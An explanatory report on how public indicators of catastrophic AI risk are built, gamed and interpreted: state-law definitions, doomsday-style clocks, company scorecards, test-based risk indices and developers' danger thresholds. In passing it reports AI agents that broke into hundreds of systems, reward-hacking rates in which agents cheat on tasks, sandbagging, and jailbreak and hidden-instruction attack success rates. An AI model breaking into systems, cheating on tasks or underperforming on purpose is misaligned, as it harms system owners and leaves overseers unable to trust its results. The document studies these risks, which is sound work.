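# Public indicators of catastrophic risk from frontier AI: how they are measured, how they are gamed, and whether they can be believed

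## What is a public indicator of catastrophic AI risk?

A public indicator of catastrophic AI risk is a published number, grade, colour or level that people outside the AI industry can use to judge how much danger advanced AI poses. Existing examples include clocks, scorecards, dashboards and the danger levels, for instance "High" and "Critical", that developers such as OpenAI assign to their own models. People use these indicators much as they use weather warnings or credit ratings, because they lack the time or access to examine the evidence themselves. This works only if the indicator measures the right thing and its publisher has either no strong reason or no easy way to distort it.

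### Frontier models and catastrophes

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Because it is general-purpose, it is hard to tell how much harm it could do. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that methods for anticipating misuse of these systems remain immature, because what a model can do depends on its prompts, its tools and the software around it.

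Lawmakers use computing power as a stand-in for capability. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. The legislature knew this was a rough proxy. It told the state's Department of Technology to review the definition every year, and acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may also come to pose significant catastrophic risk.

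The same act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

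New York and Illinois now use the same figures, which appear in the New York State Senate text of the amended RAISE Act and in a version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that predates final passage. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm summary, describes the signed Illinois definition as virtually identical to the other two and gives January 1, 2027 as the effective date of both the Illinois and New York laws. New York's original act set its line at 100 or more people or at least $1 billion, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53 gives a figure of more than 100 people. The casualty figure therefore halved during drafting, while the money figure stayed the same. Some duties still differ.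 California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, whereas the Illinois bill, before final passage, gave them 72 hours.

These definitions set a minimum severity for the harm but no minimum probability, since "material" could mean a one-in-ten chance or a one-in-ten-thousand chance. They also put an accident that seriously injures 51 people in the same category as a pandemic, so two indicators of "catastrophic risk" could track events that differ in size by a factor of a million.

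Most evidence about frontier models comes from capability tests, which are sets of tasks that measure what a model can do, including dangerous things such as finding exploitable flaws in software or solving problems that arise in a virology laboratory. Developers compare the results with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability set in advance at which they say they will add protections or stop. SB 53 requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish how they define and assess these thresholds.

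### Why ability is not the same as risk

Ziosi and colleagues give priority to a definition from international safety standards, in which risk combines the probability of harm to people with the severity of that harm. A capability test measures neither directly. If a model can guide someone through a virology experiment, its ability is how good the guidance is when the model tries. Its behaviour is what it does in practice, such as whether it refuses a suspicious request or takes steps that nobody asked for. Its safeguards are the measures that stop its abilities from causing harm, including trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring of users. Its exposure is the number and kind of people and computer systems it can reach. The probability of harm depends on all of these and on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to make a pathogen and whether they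 can get the materials.

A model's ability can be a poor guide to its risk, as the computer scientist Stephen Casper illustrated in an October 2026 interview, the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*. He is a co-author of a Belfer Center paper on AI-enabled terrorism that uses the same thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion. Users can reach a closed model only through its developer, who can combine refusals, input and output monitors, and user monitoring. Casper thinks these safeguards together make a model very secure against consistent misuse, though not perfectly so. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and a user can then remove its refusals through further training for a few thousand dollars at most. He counted about 15,000 such "uncensored" models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models. An open model that scores slightly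 lower than a closed one on a test of biological knowledge may therefore well pose the greater risk of a terrorist attack.

Casper's comparison holds for misuse by people, but it is less reassuring about a model's own conduct. Filtering users' requests does little to stop an agent (a model that takes actions on a computer by itself) from exceeding its instructions. The Harvard Gazette also reports that in 2026 agents built by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic went rogue and broke into hundreds of systems belonging to companies and governments in Australia and the United States. A model can pose this kind of danger before any customer has used it, so SB 53 also requires large developers to assess risks from internal use.

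Ability is still useful to measure. Casper estimates that open models trail closed ones by about six months, and he expects every possible harmful capability to spread widely eventually. If he is right, a high score for a well-guarded closed model is weak evidence of danger today but fairly strong evidence of danger next year. An indicator of ability is therefore best read as a forecast, and its publisher should label it as one.

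### The two jobs of a warning

A warning can give people information they did not have. It can also let them act together, because each person who hears it knows that the others have heard it too. Philosophers and economists call this common knowledge: everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A warning does only one of these two things more often than one might expect, and much of the argument about AI warnings has been about whether they let people act together.

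The argument goes back to *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2017 essay by the AI-risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The essay starts with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted or reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned indifference. Yudkowsky's explanation is that people hide their worry to avoid looking foolish, then take one another's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms involve no fire, but it lets people leave the building without fear of looking foolish.

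He then argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, will have no such alarm. Even leading experts can fail to see a breakthrough coming, and people with average knowledge of the field will do worse. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one. He also argues that milestones are hard for experts to interpret. The impressive tasks that machines manage first tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated, so observers learn from each success partly that AI has advanced and partly that the task was easier than it looked. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, they learned mostly about chess. There will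 be signs that AGI is coming, but someone will always be able to argue that they mean something else.

Yudkowsky also doubted that confident forecasts of distant AGI rested on any worked-out model. He asked a panel of eminent researchers to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI could not achieve within two years, and after a silence he got two tentative answers. He also cited a 2017 survey in which researchers gave an even chance that all occupations would be automated within 121 years, while others asked a similar question about all tasks said 44 years. The survey is weaker evidence than it looks, because, as commenters under the essay noted, the 121-year group had first estimated dates for automating several individual occupations. One commenter suggested that these researchers then gave a later final date to be consistent with their earlier answers.

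Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, who had led that survey, replied in Grace (2021). She accepted that the fear of looking frightened makes people less cautious, but denied that alarms are how they usually get past it. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, participants who sat among actors stayed put even though a fire alarm was also ringing. In another experiment, people who heard an alarm waited for somebody to tell them what to do. She thought that when alarms do work, it is mostly for mundane reasons. They wake people who are asleep, make an unbearable noise, and give nervous people a reason to leave other than their own fear. In schools and dormitories, they also carry authority because someone will be angry with those who stay inside.

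Grace also looked at dangers other than fire. Concern about the ozone layer and about recombinant DNA began in small groups and grew through investigation and dispute, and no single moment settled the question for everyone. She expected concern about AI to grow the same way, more slowly than it should but with nothing close to paralysis. Her evidence is informal (video clips, social media posts, quick readings of history) and she presents much of it as a guess, but it is enough to undermine the idea that the public does nothing until there is a clear alarm.

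For designing indicators, the most useful point in Grace's reply is that people build fire alarms. Somebody decided long in advance how much smoke should trigger the alarm and what everyone should do on hearing it, and could do so without seeming afraid because there was no fire at the time. A commenter on *Beyond fire alarms*, the LessWrong version of her essay, used this point against her, arguing that if common knowledge appears only where somebody has made the effort to create it, then the rarity of alarms is itself the problem. Grace conceded that an alarm that works through authority doesn't have to be more accurate than the people who obey it.

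Public indicators may be more useful than Yudkowsky's conclusion might suggest, because he was writing about signs that AGI is near. A narrower system could cause harm on the scale that the state laws describe, and testers can check directly for some of the abilities it would need. But his objection still applies to thresholds for action. If experts can explain away a high score after the event, agreeing on a threshold in advance does not ensure that they will agree on how to respond when a system reaches it.

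### Cheap talk, costly signals and Goodhart's law

Even a well-placed threshold depends on the honesty of whoever reports the reading, and for frontier models that is often the developer. Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. Cheap talk can be informative when speaker and listener want the same outcome. It is much less informative when a developer wants to release a model and the public wants to know whether it is dangerous, because the developer would call the model safe in either case.

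A costly signal is a statement that is believable because the sender would lose by making it falsely. The standard example is a ten-year guarantee, which a manufacturer of good refrigerators can offer at little expense, while a manufacturer of bad ones would go broke paying for repairs. Expense alone doesn't make a signal believable. A lavish safety conference costs an honest company as much as a dishonest one, so it doesn't help the audience tell them apart.

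Law can make developers' statements about risk more credible by penalizing false ones. The AGORA text of SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, and provides for civil penalties. As written, the ban covers exaggerated danger as well as false reassurance. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, which probably weakens it. The exemption does not protect a company that invents a test result, but it may well protect one that chooses the most reassuring interpretation of ambiguous results, and assigning a danger level involves many such choices.

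Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for its results. Schools whose funding depends on exam results teach to the exam, and the results rise faster than the pupils' knowledge. Similarly, if a low score on a danger test lets a company release its model sooner, the company has a reason to prefer tests on which its models score low, which can make the scores less reliable even if nobody lies.

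### A worked example

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 2% of new frontier models are dangerous, and that an alarm goes off for 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 models, 200 are dangerous, and the alarm goes off for 160 of them and for 980 of the 9,800 safe models. A model that sets off the alarm therefore has a 160 in 1,140 chance of being dangerous, or about 14%. In general, with a share *p* of dangerous models, a catch rate *s* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the chance that a model is dangerous after an alarm is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

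Now suppose that developers suppress half of the true alarms.

| Case | Dangerous models | Safe models | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reporting, alarm | 160 | 980 | 14% |
| Full reporting, silence | 40 | 8,820 | 0.45% |
| Half of true alarms suppressed, alarm | 80 | 980 | 7.5% |
| Half of true alarms suppressed, silence | 120 | 8,820 | 1.3% |

With full reporting, most alarms are false, but an alarm still raises the chance of danger sevenfold from the starting 2%. If there is no alarm, the chance falls to less than a quarter of that 2%. Suppression cuts the chance of danger after an alarm by about half and triples the chance when no alarm is reported. The arithmetic is the same whether a company hides the alarms or, as in Goodhart's law, tunes its models until the test catches 40% of the dangerous ones instead of 80%.

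A company that doesn't know which of its alarms are true may withhold half of them at random. A published alarm then still implies a 14% chance of danger, because true and false alarms have fallen by the same proportion, but silence again implies a chance of about 1.3%. Anyone who checked only the published alarms would find them as accurate as before. If developers suppressed every true alarm, silence would imply a 2.2% chance of danger, slightly higher than the 2% people would have assumed with no indicator.

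## How do today's clocks, scorecards and dashboards arrive at their readings?

If developers can suppress their own alarms, it helps to have indicators that others publish. A magazine, a business school, several research groups, a security company and a government institute produce them. Some choose a number by judgement, some grade companies on their conduct, and others calculate scores from tests of the models. The method determines what a reader can conclude when the number changes. None of these indicators gives a probability of catastrophe, although some appear to.

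### Clocks set by judgement

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine that veterans of the Manhattan Project founded in 1945, has published the Doomsday Clock since 1947. Midnight represents a human-made catastrophe, and the time left represents how close the magazine judges it to be. The artist Martyl Langsdorf, who designed the first clock for a cover, chose seven minutes to midnight because it looked good on the page. The editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, decided when to move the hand until he died in 1973, and a board of experts has decided since. The board consults a group of sponsors that includes several Nobel laureates, and announces the time each January. In January 2026 it set the clock to 85 seconds to midnight, closer than ever before, and cited AI along with nuclear weapons, climate change and biological threats.

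The board sets the time by discussion and has no formula for converting a new missile or AI model into seconds. The clock had stood at 89 seconds the year before, and nobody can tell from the two readings how much of the four-second change was due to AI. AI could even have become safer during the year while relations between nuclear powers got worse. The written statement accompanying the time is a much better guide to the board's concerns about AI.

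The clock is also slow. It stood at seven minutes in October 1962, when the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, and it did not move, because the crisis ended before anyone could reset it. It next moved in 1963, back to twelve minutes, after both countries agreed to a partial nuclear test ban. Rabinowitch held that the clock should reflect lasting changes in the level of danger, not the ups and downs of diplomacy. That is a reasonable aim for an annual indicator, but it makes the clock useless as a warning of a crisis that lasts thirteen days, and an AI emergency could well be as short.

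The *AI Safety Clock*, which the Swiss business school IMD launched in 2024, uses the same format for AI alone. Midnight is the point at which "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence" could do significant harm, meaning a system that excels at mental work in many fields, operates without supervision and can act in the physical world. IMD's researchers track these three abilities, which they call sophistication, autonomy and execution, as well as regulation, which can slow the clock or turn it back. They use a dashboard that monitors more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, along with desk research and expert opinion.

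The first reading was 29 minutes to midnight, and by March 2026 the clock stood at 18. IMD gave many reasons for the latest reading, including that developers had released four major frontier models within 25 days, that large companies had started to use AI agents routinely, and that the US government was pressing AI companies to remove safety guardrails from their models. It also cited the European Union starting to enforce its AI law, which presumably counted against moving the clock closer to midnight.

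The school describes its inputs in detail but gives no rule for converting each into minutes, so someone with the same evidence could have defended 15 minutes or 22. Some of the inputs are also weak evidence of danger. For example, four launches in 25 days may show only that four companies timed their releases around one another.

IMD's explanations for the two readings are more informative than the minutes. At launch, it wrote that AI agents were at an early but fast-moving stage and that critical infrastructure made little use of advanced AI. By the 18-minute reading, it wrote that agents had become mainstream in business and that AI had entered critical infrastructure. An outsider could check those claims by surveying companies and power grid operators, but has no way to test whether the change justifies moving the clock eleven minutes.

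No event could show either clock to be wrong. The IMD hand moved eleven minutes in about a year and a half, and at that pace it would reach midnight in the second half of 2028. But IMD calls the reading symbolic and says it does not claim to predict uncontrolled AGI, so it would have nothing to retract if none appeared by the end of 2028. Yet it dismisses most of other people's forecasts as speculative opinion. It cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who put the chance of human extinction within 30 years at 10% without strict regulation. His number may be a guess, but other people can at least compare it with their own estimates and argue about the difference.

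Both publishers could test their clocks without waiting for a catastrophe by giving the same evidence to two panels that cannot confer and seeing whether the panels choose similar times. IMD says it combines independent assessments to improve accuracy, so it could also publish how far its assessors disagree. A reading of 18 minutes would mean more if their answers ran from 16 to 20 than if they ran from 5 to 40.

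The IMD clock and the Doomsday Clock both count down to midnight but don't share a scale, which people may not realize. IMD presents its reading of 18 minutes to midnight as a reason for vigilance, yet the Doomsday Clock has never been farther from midnight than 17 minutes, in 1991, at the end of the Cold War. The clocks also move at very different speeds, though neither speed measures a change in probability. Between January 2024 and January 2026, the *Bulletin* moved the Doomsday Clock from 90 seconds to 85, a reduction of about 6%, while the IMD clock lost 38% of its distance in a slightly shorter, partly overlapping period.

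### Grades for company conduct

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives letter grades to individual companies. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index about twice a year. The fourth edition, from July 2026, covers nine companies.

The institute's staff first collect evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. Six indicators cover how a company tests its models for danger, nine cover current harms, and ten cover what the company discloses and how it behaves in public debate. The other three domains have four indicators each. They are safety frameworks (the documents in which developers set out their thresholds and promised protections), governance, and "existential safety", which covers plans for keeping control of much more powerful AI. The evidence for this edition came from public documents up to 3 June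 2026 and a survey that five of the nine companies answered.

Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, then read the evidence and grade the companies in each domain. The grades follow an absolute standard, so every company could fail. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages the grades and keeps the individual ones confidential.

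The table below shows the overall results. The last column is a recalculation that rounds each score to the nearest letter on the institute's own scale, where a C is worth 2.0, a C+ 2.3 and a B- 2.7.

| Company | Score | Published grade | Nearest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
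| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

The published letter grades are consistent with always rounding scores down, which affects the headline results. The Future of Life Institute stresses that three companies failed, one each from the United States, China and Europe, but with rounding to the nearest grade, only Mistral, the European company, would have failed. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, although its score is only 0.02 short of a C+. If all seven experts graded OpenAI in all six domains, and the domains counted equally, its score is an average of 42 grades. Raising three of those grades by one step, such as from C to C+, would have kept OpenAI at a C+. The gap between Anthropic and Mistral is far too large to come from rounding, but a one-step change between editions may mean very little.

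The institute kept 35 indicators from the winter 2025 edition and also added two, on how companies respond to major safety incidents and on military uses of AI. A company's grade could therefore fall because the institute had started counting something the company was already doing. More awkwardly, two disclosure indicators out of the 37 let a company improve its grade by cooperating with the institute. One gives credit for taking part in the institute's survey, and the other for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organized.

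Because the experts choose their own weights in private, readers cannot recalculate a grade or find the judgement that produced it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) instead scores the safety frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria, each with a fixed, stated weight. The criteria come from risk management in AI and in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The paper publishes a supporting quotation and reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so a company that objects to its total can identify the exact score it disputes. The weights are still a matter of judgement, but everyone can see them. The drawback is that the paper assesses only what developers have written down, whereas the Future of Life Institute also considers how they have behaved.

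Neither scorecard measures how dangerous a company's models are. The grades in the Future of Life Institute's index reflect how well a company tests, discloses and plans. Anthropic has the highest grade and Mistral the lowest. Yet the institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks for them, sometimes for less than $50 a run. It does not credit Mistral with anything comparable. Anyone who used the grades to decide which company's models to worry about would get the order roughly backwards.

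For catastrophic risk, the existential safety grades are more useful than the overall ones, which also cover watermarking and user privacy. Anthropic and OpenAI have the best grade in that domain, a D+, and six of the nine companies have an F. The experts were especially critical of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or abandoning promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. A company can lose marks for this even in a year when its models have not changed. This is a strength of grading conduct, because a broken promise is evidence of how a company will behave in an emergency, and no test of a model would reveal it.

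### Scores calculated from tests of the models

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organization, tries to measure the models directly. In 2025 it launched a monitoring platform that covers 15 developers worldwide and four kinds of danger: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control, meaning AI that escapes human direction. For each kind, the platform gives a model a capability score and a safety score, then combines the two into a Risk Index. A model scores high on the index when it is able to do harm and does little to prevent it.

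The capability scores come from tests such as CyBench, a set of hacking exercises, and BioLP-Bench, in which a model has to find errors in laboratory instructions. The safety scores come from tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests and resists jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. For loss of control, Concordia also uses a test of honesty, reasoning that a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities and intentions.

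Concordia's first report, on the third quarter of 2025, found that the highest Risk Index had risen over the previous year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. The last figure means that the worst-scoring model's index was 50% higher than that of the worst-scoring model a year earlier. Because the index's units have no meaning outside it, this does not show that loss of control had become 50% more likely. Concordia reports the highest value so far, so the reported value can rise or stay level but cannot fall, even if every developer releases a safer model next quarter.

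The weights in such an index can determine which model ranks as most dangerous. Suppose a model's risk is *C* × (1 − *wS*/100), where *C* is its capability score, *S* is its safety score, and *w* is a number between 0 and 1 for how much we trust the safeguards. Model A has a capability score of 80 and a safety score of 90, Model B has 50 for both, and Model C has 45 and 60. If we trust the safeguards fully, A's risk is 80 × (1 − 0.9), or 8.

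| Trust in safeguards (*w*) | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full (1) | 8 | 25 | 18 |
| Half (0.5) | 44 | 37.5 | 31.5 |
| None (0) | 80 | 50 | 45 |

With full trust, A is the least risky of the three, and with half trust it is the most risky. A becomes riskier than B when *w* falls below about 0.64, so two careful people who disagree moderately about safeguards could rank A and B in opposite orders. But B is riskier than C at every value of *w*, because B is both more capable and less safe. Concordia uses this kind of comparison to identify the models for which no other model has both a higher capability score and a lower safety score. Most of them were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These were far more capable than other models but about equally safe. That finding is more robust than any single ranking because it doesn't depend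 on the weights.

Safety scores make a large difference to Concordia's results. The most capable models in its sample came mainly from companies that keep their models closed, yet OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low Risk Indices in all four areas. Those low indices are reassuring if the companies' safeguards hold, but the capability scores are more relevant for readers worried about stolen models or new jailbreaks.

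Separating the scores is even more important for open-weight models. Concordia found that these were generally about as safe as closed models, but it tested them as released, before users could remove their refusals. An index that gives open and closed models equal credit for refusals will therefore underestimate the danger from the open ones.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) avoids the problem of weights by reporting only ability, as the research groups METR and Epoch AI do with their time horizon and capabilities index. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks the best model so far in several fields. In 2023, models could handle cyber tasks suited to an apprentice with less than a year's experience, and in 2025 they began to complete tasks that usually take a person ten years to learn. Their success rate on hour-long software tasks rose from below 5% in late 2023 to above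 40%. In chemistry and biology, they now do better than people with doctorates at planning experiments and solving laboratory problems.

These descriptions are easier to interpret than index points because a reader can picture an apprentice and an expert. Like Concordia's maximum, they can move in only one direction, which makes more sense here because people rarely lose an ability that the best model has demonstrated. They don't cover safeguards or how many people will use the ability to do harm. AISI considers evaluation too young a science to certify that a system is safe, but values independent tests for checking companies' claims and encouraging companies to do better.

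### Coloured zones

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute that also trains its own models, sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Its researchers start with outcomes they consider unacceptable, called red lines. They then work out how each outcome could come about by describing where the model is deployed, who or what poses the threat, and which abilities the harm would require. Yellow lines mark concrete scenarios that could lead to those outcomes.

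Each colour stands for a recommended action as well as a level of concern. A green model can go into ordinary use with continued monitoring. A yellow model needs stronger protections and a controlled release. The developer of a red model should suspend development or deployment until the risk is under control. A change of colour therefore has a definite meaning, unlike a clock's move from 20 minutes to 18. But the laboratory has no power to suspend the many models it tests that belong to other companies, so for those models the colour is only advice.

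Zones also hide differences between the models within them. In July 2025 the laboratory placed every model it had tested in the green or yellow zone. A model just past the yellow line receives the same colour and advice as one just short of the red line, although the second may need only one more upgrade to become unacceptable. A publisher could solve this by printing the underlying scores beside the colours, though the display would be less simple.

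### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

The newest of these indicators, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from the AI security company Gray Swan, appeared on 1 December 2026. It is a public database of results for 78 models on 17 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). It covers nine areas of risk, four of which the company classes as catastrophic: chemical weapons, biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The company tests new models as developers release them, and keeps the test questions private so that they do not end up in training data. The home page shows the results of each test but no overall score.

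Two of the tests measure how often an attacker can get a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. For chemical weapons, the chance that a single attempt succeeds was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. But attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, 50 of them would give a 51% chance of at least one success against Astra and a 95% chance against Neon. These are rough illustrations, because real attackers learn from their failures and developers can ban them. Still, a rate per attempt can make a model look much safer than it would be against a persistent attacker.

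The test for loss of control measures reward hacking, which is when an agent cheats to get a good score without doing the task properly. Gray Swan runs each agent through 25 ordinary scenarios and averages the share of runs in which it cheats. Astra's average was 0.8%. That could mean the model almost never cheats in any scenario, or that it cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. The difference matters to a developer deciding whether to trust the model with a particular job.

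Some of the attacks come from public competitions that the company calls the Arena. In the November 2026 contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, about 2.8% of which succeeded. Only about a quarter of the participants succeeded even once, so skill is uneven. This complicates comparisons over time, because success rates could rise against unchanged models if next year's participants are better or share their methods more. The safest comparisons are between models that faced the same attacks in the same round.

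Gray Swan has commercial ties to the companies whose models it compares. Its sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, offers developers independent findings rigorous enough to cite when they publish a model. An October 2026 press release listed in Gray Swan's *Latest News* says that leading AI labs helped fund a $300,000 prize pool for an Arena contest. According to *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, a Fakti.bg news report on the tracker, Nvidia, which also has models in the comparison, worked with Gray Swan to introduce 12 of the 17 tests.

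The early results give little sign that the company is lenient towards its customers and partners, which is the obvious worry. In a test of whether hidden instructions in a document or web page can hijack a model, Fakti.bg reports that attacks succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the worst figure it lists. The same model was the easiest to break in the November contest. One partner's poor result does not prove that the testing is impartial, but a biased tester would have been tempted to leave it out.

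A company that sells protection against attacks has a less obvious, opposite conflict of interest, because it gains when the public sees that models are easy to attack. On 2 December, one day after the launch, Gray Swan added results on hidden instructions for a version of the same Nvidia model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet". The company has used the name Cygnet for its own hardened models. Publishing a poor result and then a result for its own remedy may be useful to customers, but it is also advertising. The company publishes an independence policy, a method for reporting errors and a dated list of changes, which help outsiders notice such conflicts. But the test questions are private, so outsiders cannot rerun the tests exactly.

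### Where the readings disagree

In the third quarter of 2025, two of these indicators gave different impressions of the danger from cyberattacks. Shanghai AI Laboratory reported in July that no model it had tested had crossed even the yellow line for cyber offence. Concordia's report on the same quarter put its index of cyber risk at a record high, almost a third above the previous year's.

Both could easily be right, because the laboratory compared models with a fixed line and Concordia compared them with older models. Risk could rise quickly and still remain below the line. Somebody deciding whether to release a model that month needed the laboratory's answer, provided the line was in the right place, while somebody deciding how soon to prepare for the next model needed Concordia's. Neither answer was enough to estimate when models would cross the line, which takes a trend and a threshold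 measured on the same scale.

The Future of Life Institute ranks Google DeepMind third of nine companies, well above xAI, which has an F. But in the reward hacking results that Fakti.bg reports, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash has the highest rate of cheating at 62.8%, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. Anthropic also has a better grade than OpenAI, but its Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, about five times as often as OpenAI's Astra.

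Timing explains part of the difference, since the institute stopped collecting evidence in June, about six months before the tracker appeared, but the larger reason is that the two publishers measure different things. The institute gave Google DeepMind credit for extending its safety framework to cover misalignment (AI pursuing goals that its developers did not intend) and the use of models inside the company. A company can publish such a document in an afternoon, whereas getting a model to stop cheating may take months of training, and a good framework does not guarantee that the training will work. The cheating rate is therefore much better evidence of whether an agent will follow its instructions, while the institute's grade is better evidence of whether the company would look for a problem and disclose it.

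Even the tracker does not support a single verdict on Google. Gray Swan found that Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, so the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash is a poor guide to the company's other models. In the test of hidden instructions, attacks succeeded only 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, which Fakti.bg places at the safest end of the results. Google has some of the best results in the tracker and the worst one for cheating. A combined grade could put the company near the top or the bottom, depending on how much weight it gave to cheating compared with resistance to attack.

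## How do AI developers decide that a model has reached a danger level?

Most of the indicators described so far cover models that developers have already released. A developer can test a model while still training it, so the developer's danger levels can give the public an earlier warning than an outside indicator could. The developer also promises particular protections once a model reaches a given level.

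To assign a danger level, a developer imagines a catastrophe and describes what a model would have to be able to do to cause it. Testers then measure simpler abilities as proxies for the dangerous one, and experts and executives decide whether the results show that the model has reached the level. Numbers matter mainly at the testing stage. OpenAI's procedure is a useful example because the company published its rules in 2025 and first applied its highest level in September 2026.

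### From a feared outcome to a threshold in words

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's SB 53 sets a much lower threshold, at more than 50 people or $1 billion. An AI-enabled attack that killed 500 people could therefore count as a catastrophe under SB 53 but be too small to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

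OpenAI sets levels only for dangers that meet five criteria. AI must have a plausible way to cause the harm, and OpenAI must be able to test for the ability involved. The harm must be severe, beyond what people could already cause with older tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three dangers qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research. OpenAI keeps several others on a research list without levels, including sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests) and nuclear weapons. OpenAI says nobody can fully study the nuclear danger without classified information.

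A company can reasonably measure only what it can test. But when it issues no warning about a risk, that may be because its models have not reached the danger level or because it has not defined one. OpenAI has not defined a danger level for nuclear weapons, so the public cannot infer from the lack of a warning whether its models could help someone build a nuclear weapon.

Each of the three dangers has two thresholds. A "High" model significantly increases an existing risk, while a "Critical" model creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate either whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. It is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems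 without human intervention". It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new strategies against hardened targets given only a general goal.

The line between High and Critical depends heavily on the difference between "reasonably hardened" and "hardened", and on how many systems count as "many". The line is even harder to see in OpenAI's plainer descriptions. In a post on cyber resilience, OpenAI described High models as ones that can develop working zero-day attacks on "well-defended systems", or meaningfully assist with complex, stealthy intrusions. It later described a Critical model as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws across many "well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. Someone who read only these descriptions would probably struggle to explain why a Critical model needs much stronger protections than a High one.

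The 2025 framework also removed two lower levels, "low" and "medium", because OpenAI did not use them in its procedures. This simplified the company's work but made the scale less useful to everyone else, who can no longer use it to distinguish a model just short of High from a harmless one.

### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind draw their lines

Anthropic also has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1 for help with known kinds of weapon and CB-2 for help with novel ones. OpenAI similarly rates a model High if it can help a novice create a known threat. It rates a model Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process without people when connected to laboratory equipment.

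In both schemes, the higher threshold requires the more impressive ability, but not always the more dangerous one. A model that helps thousands of novices make a known pathogen could easily cause more deaths than a model that helps a handful of experts design a new one. The higher threshold matters more if the new pathogen would be far deadlier or if existing vaccines and treatments would not work against it.

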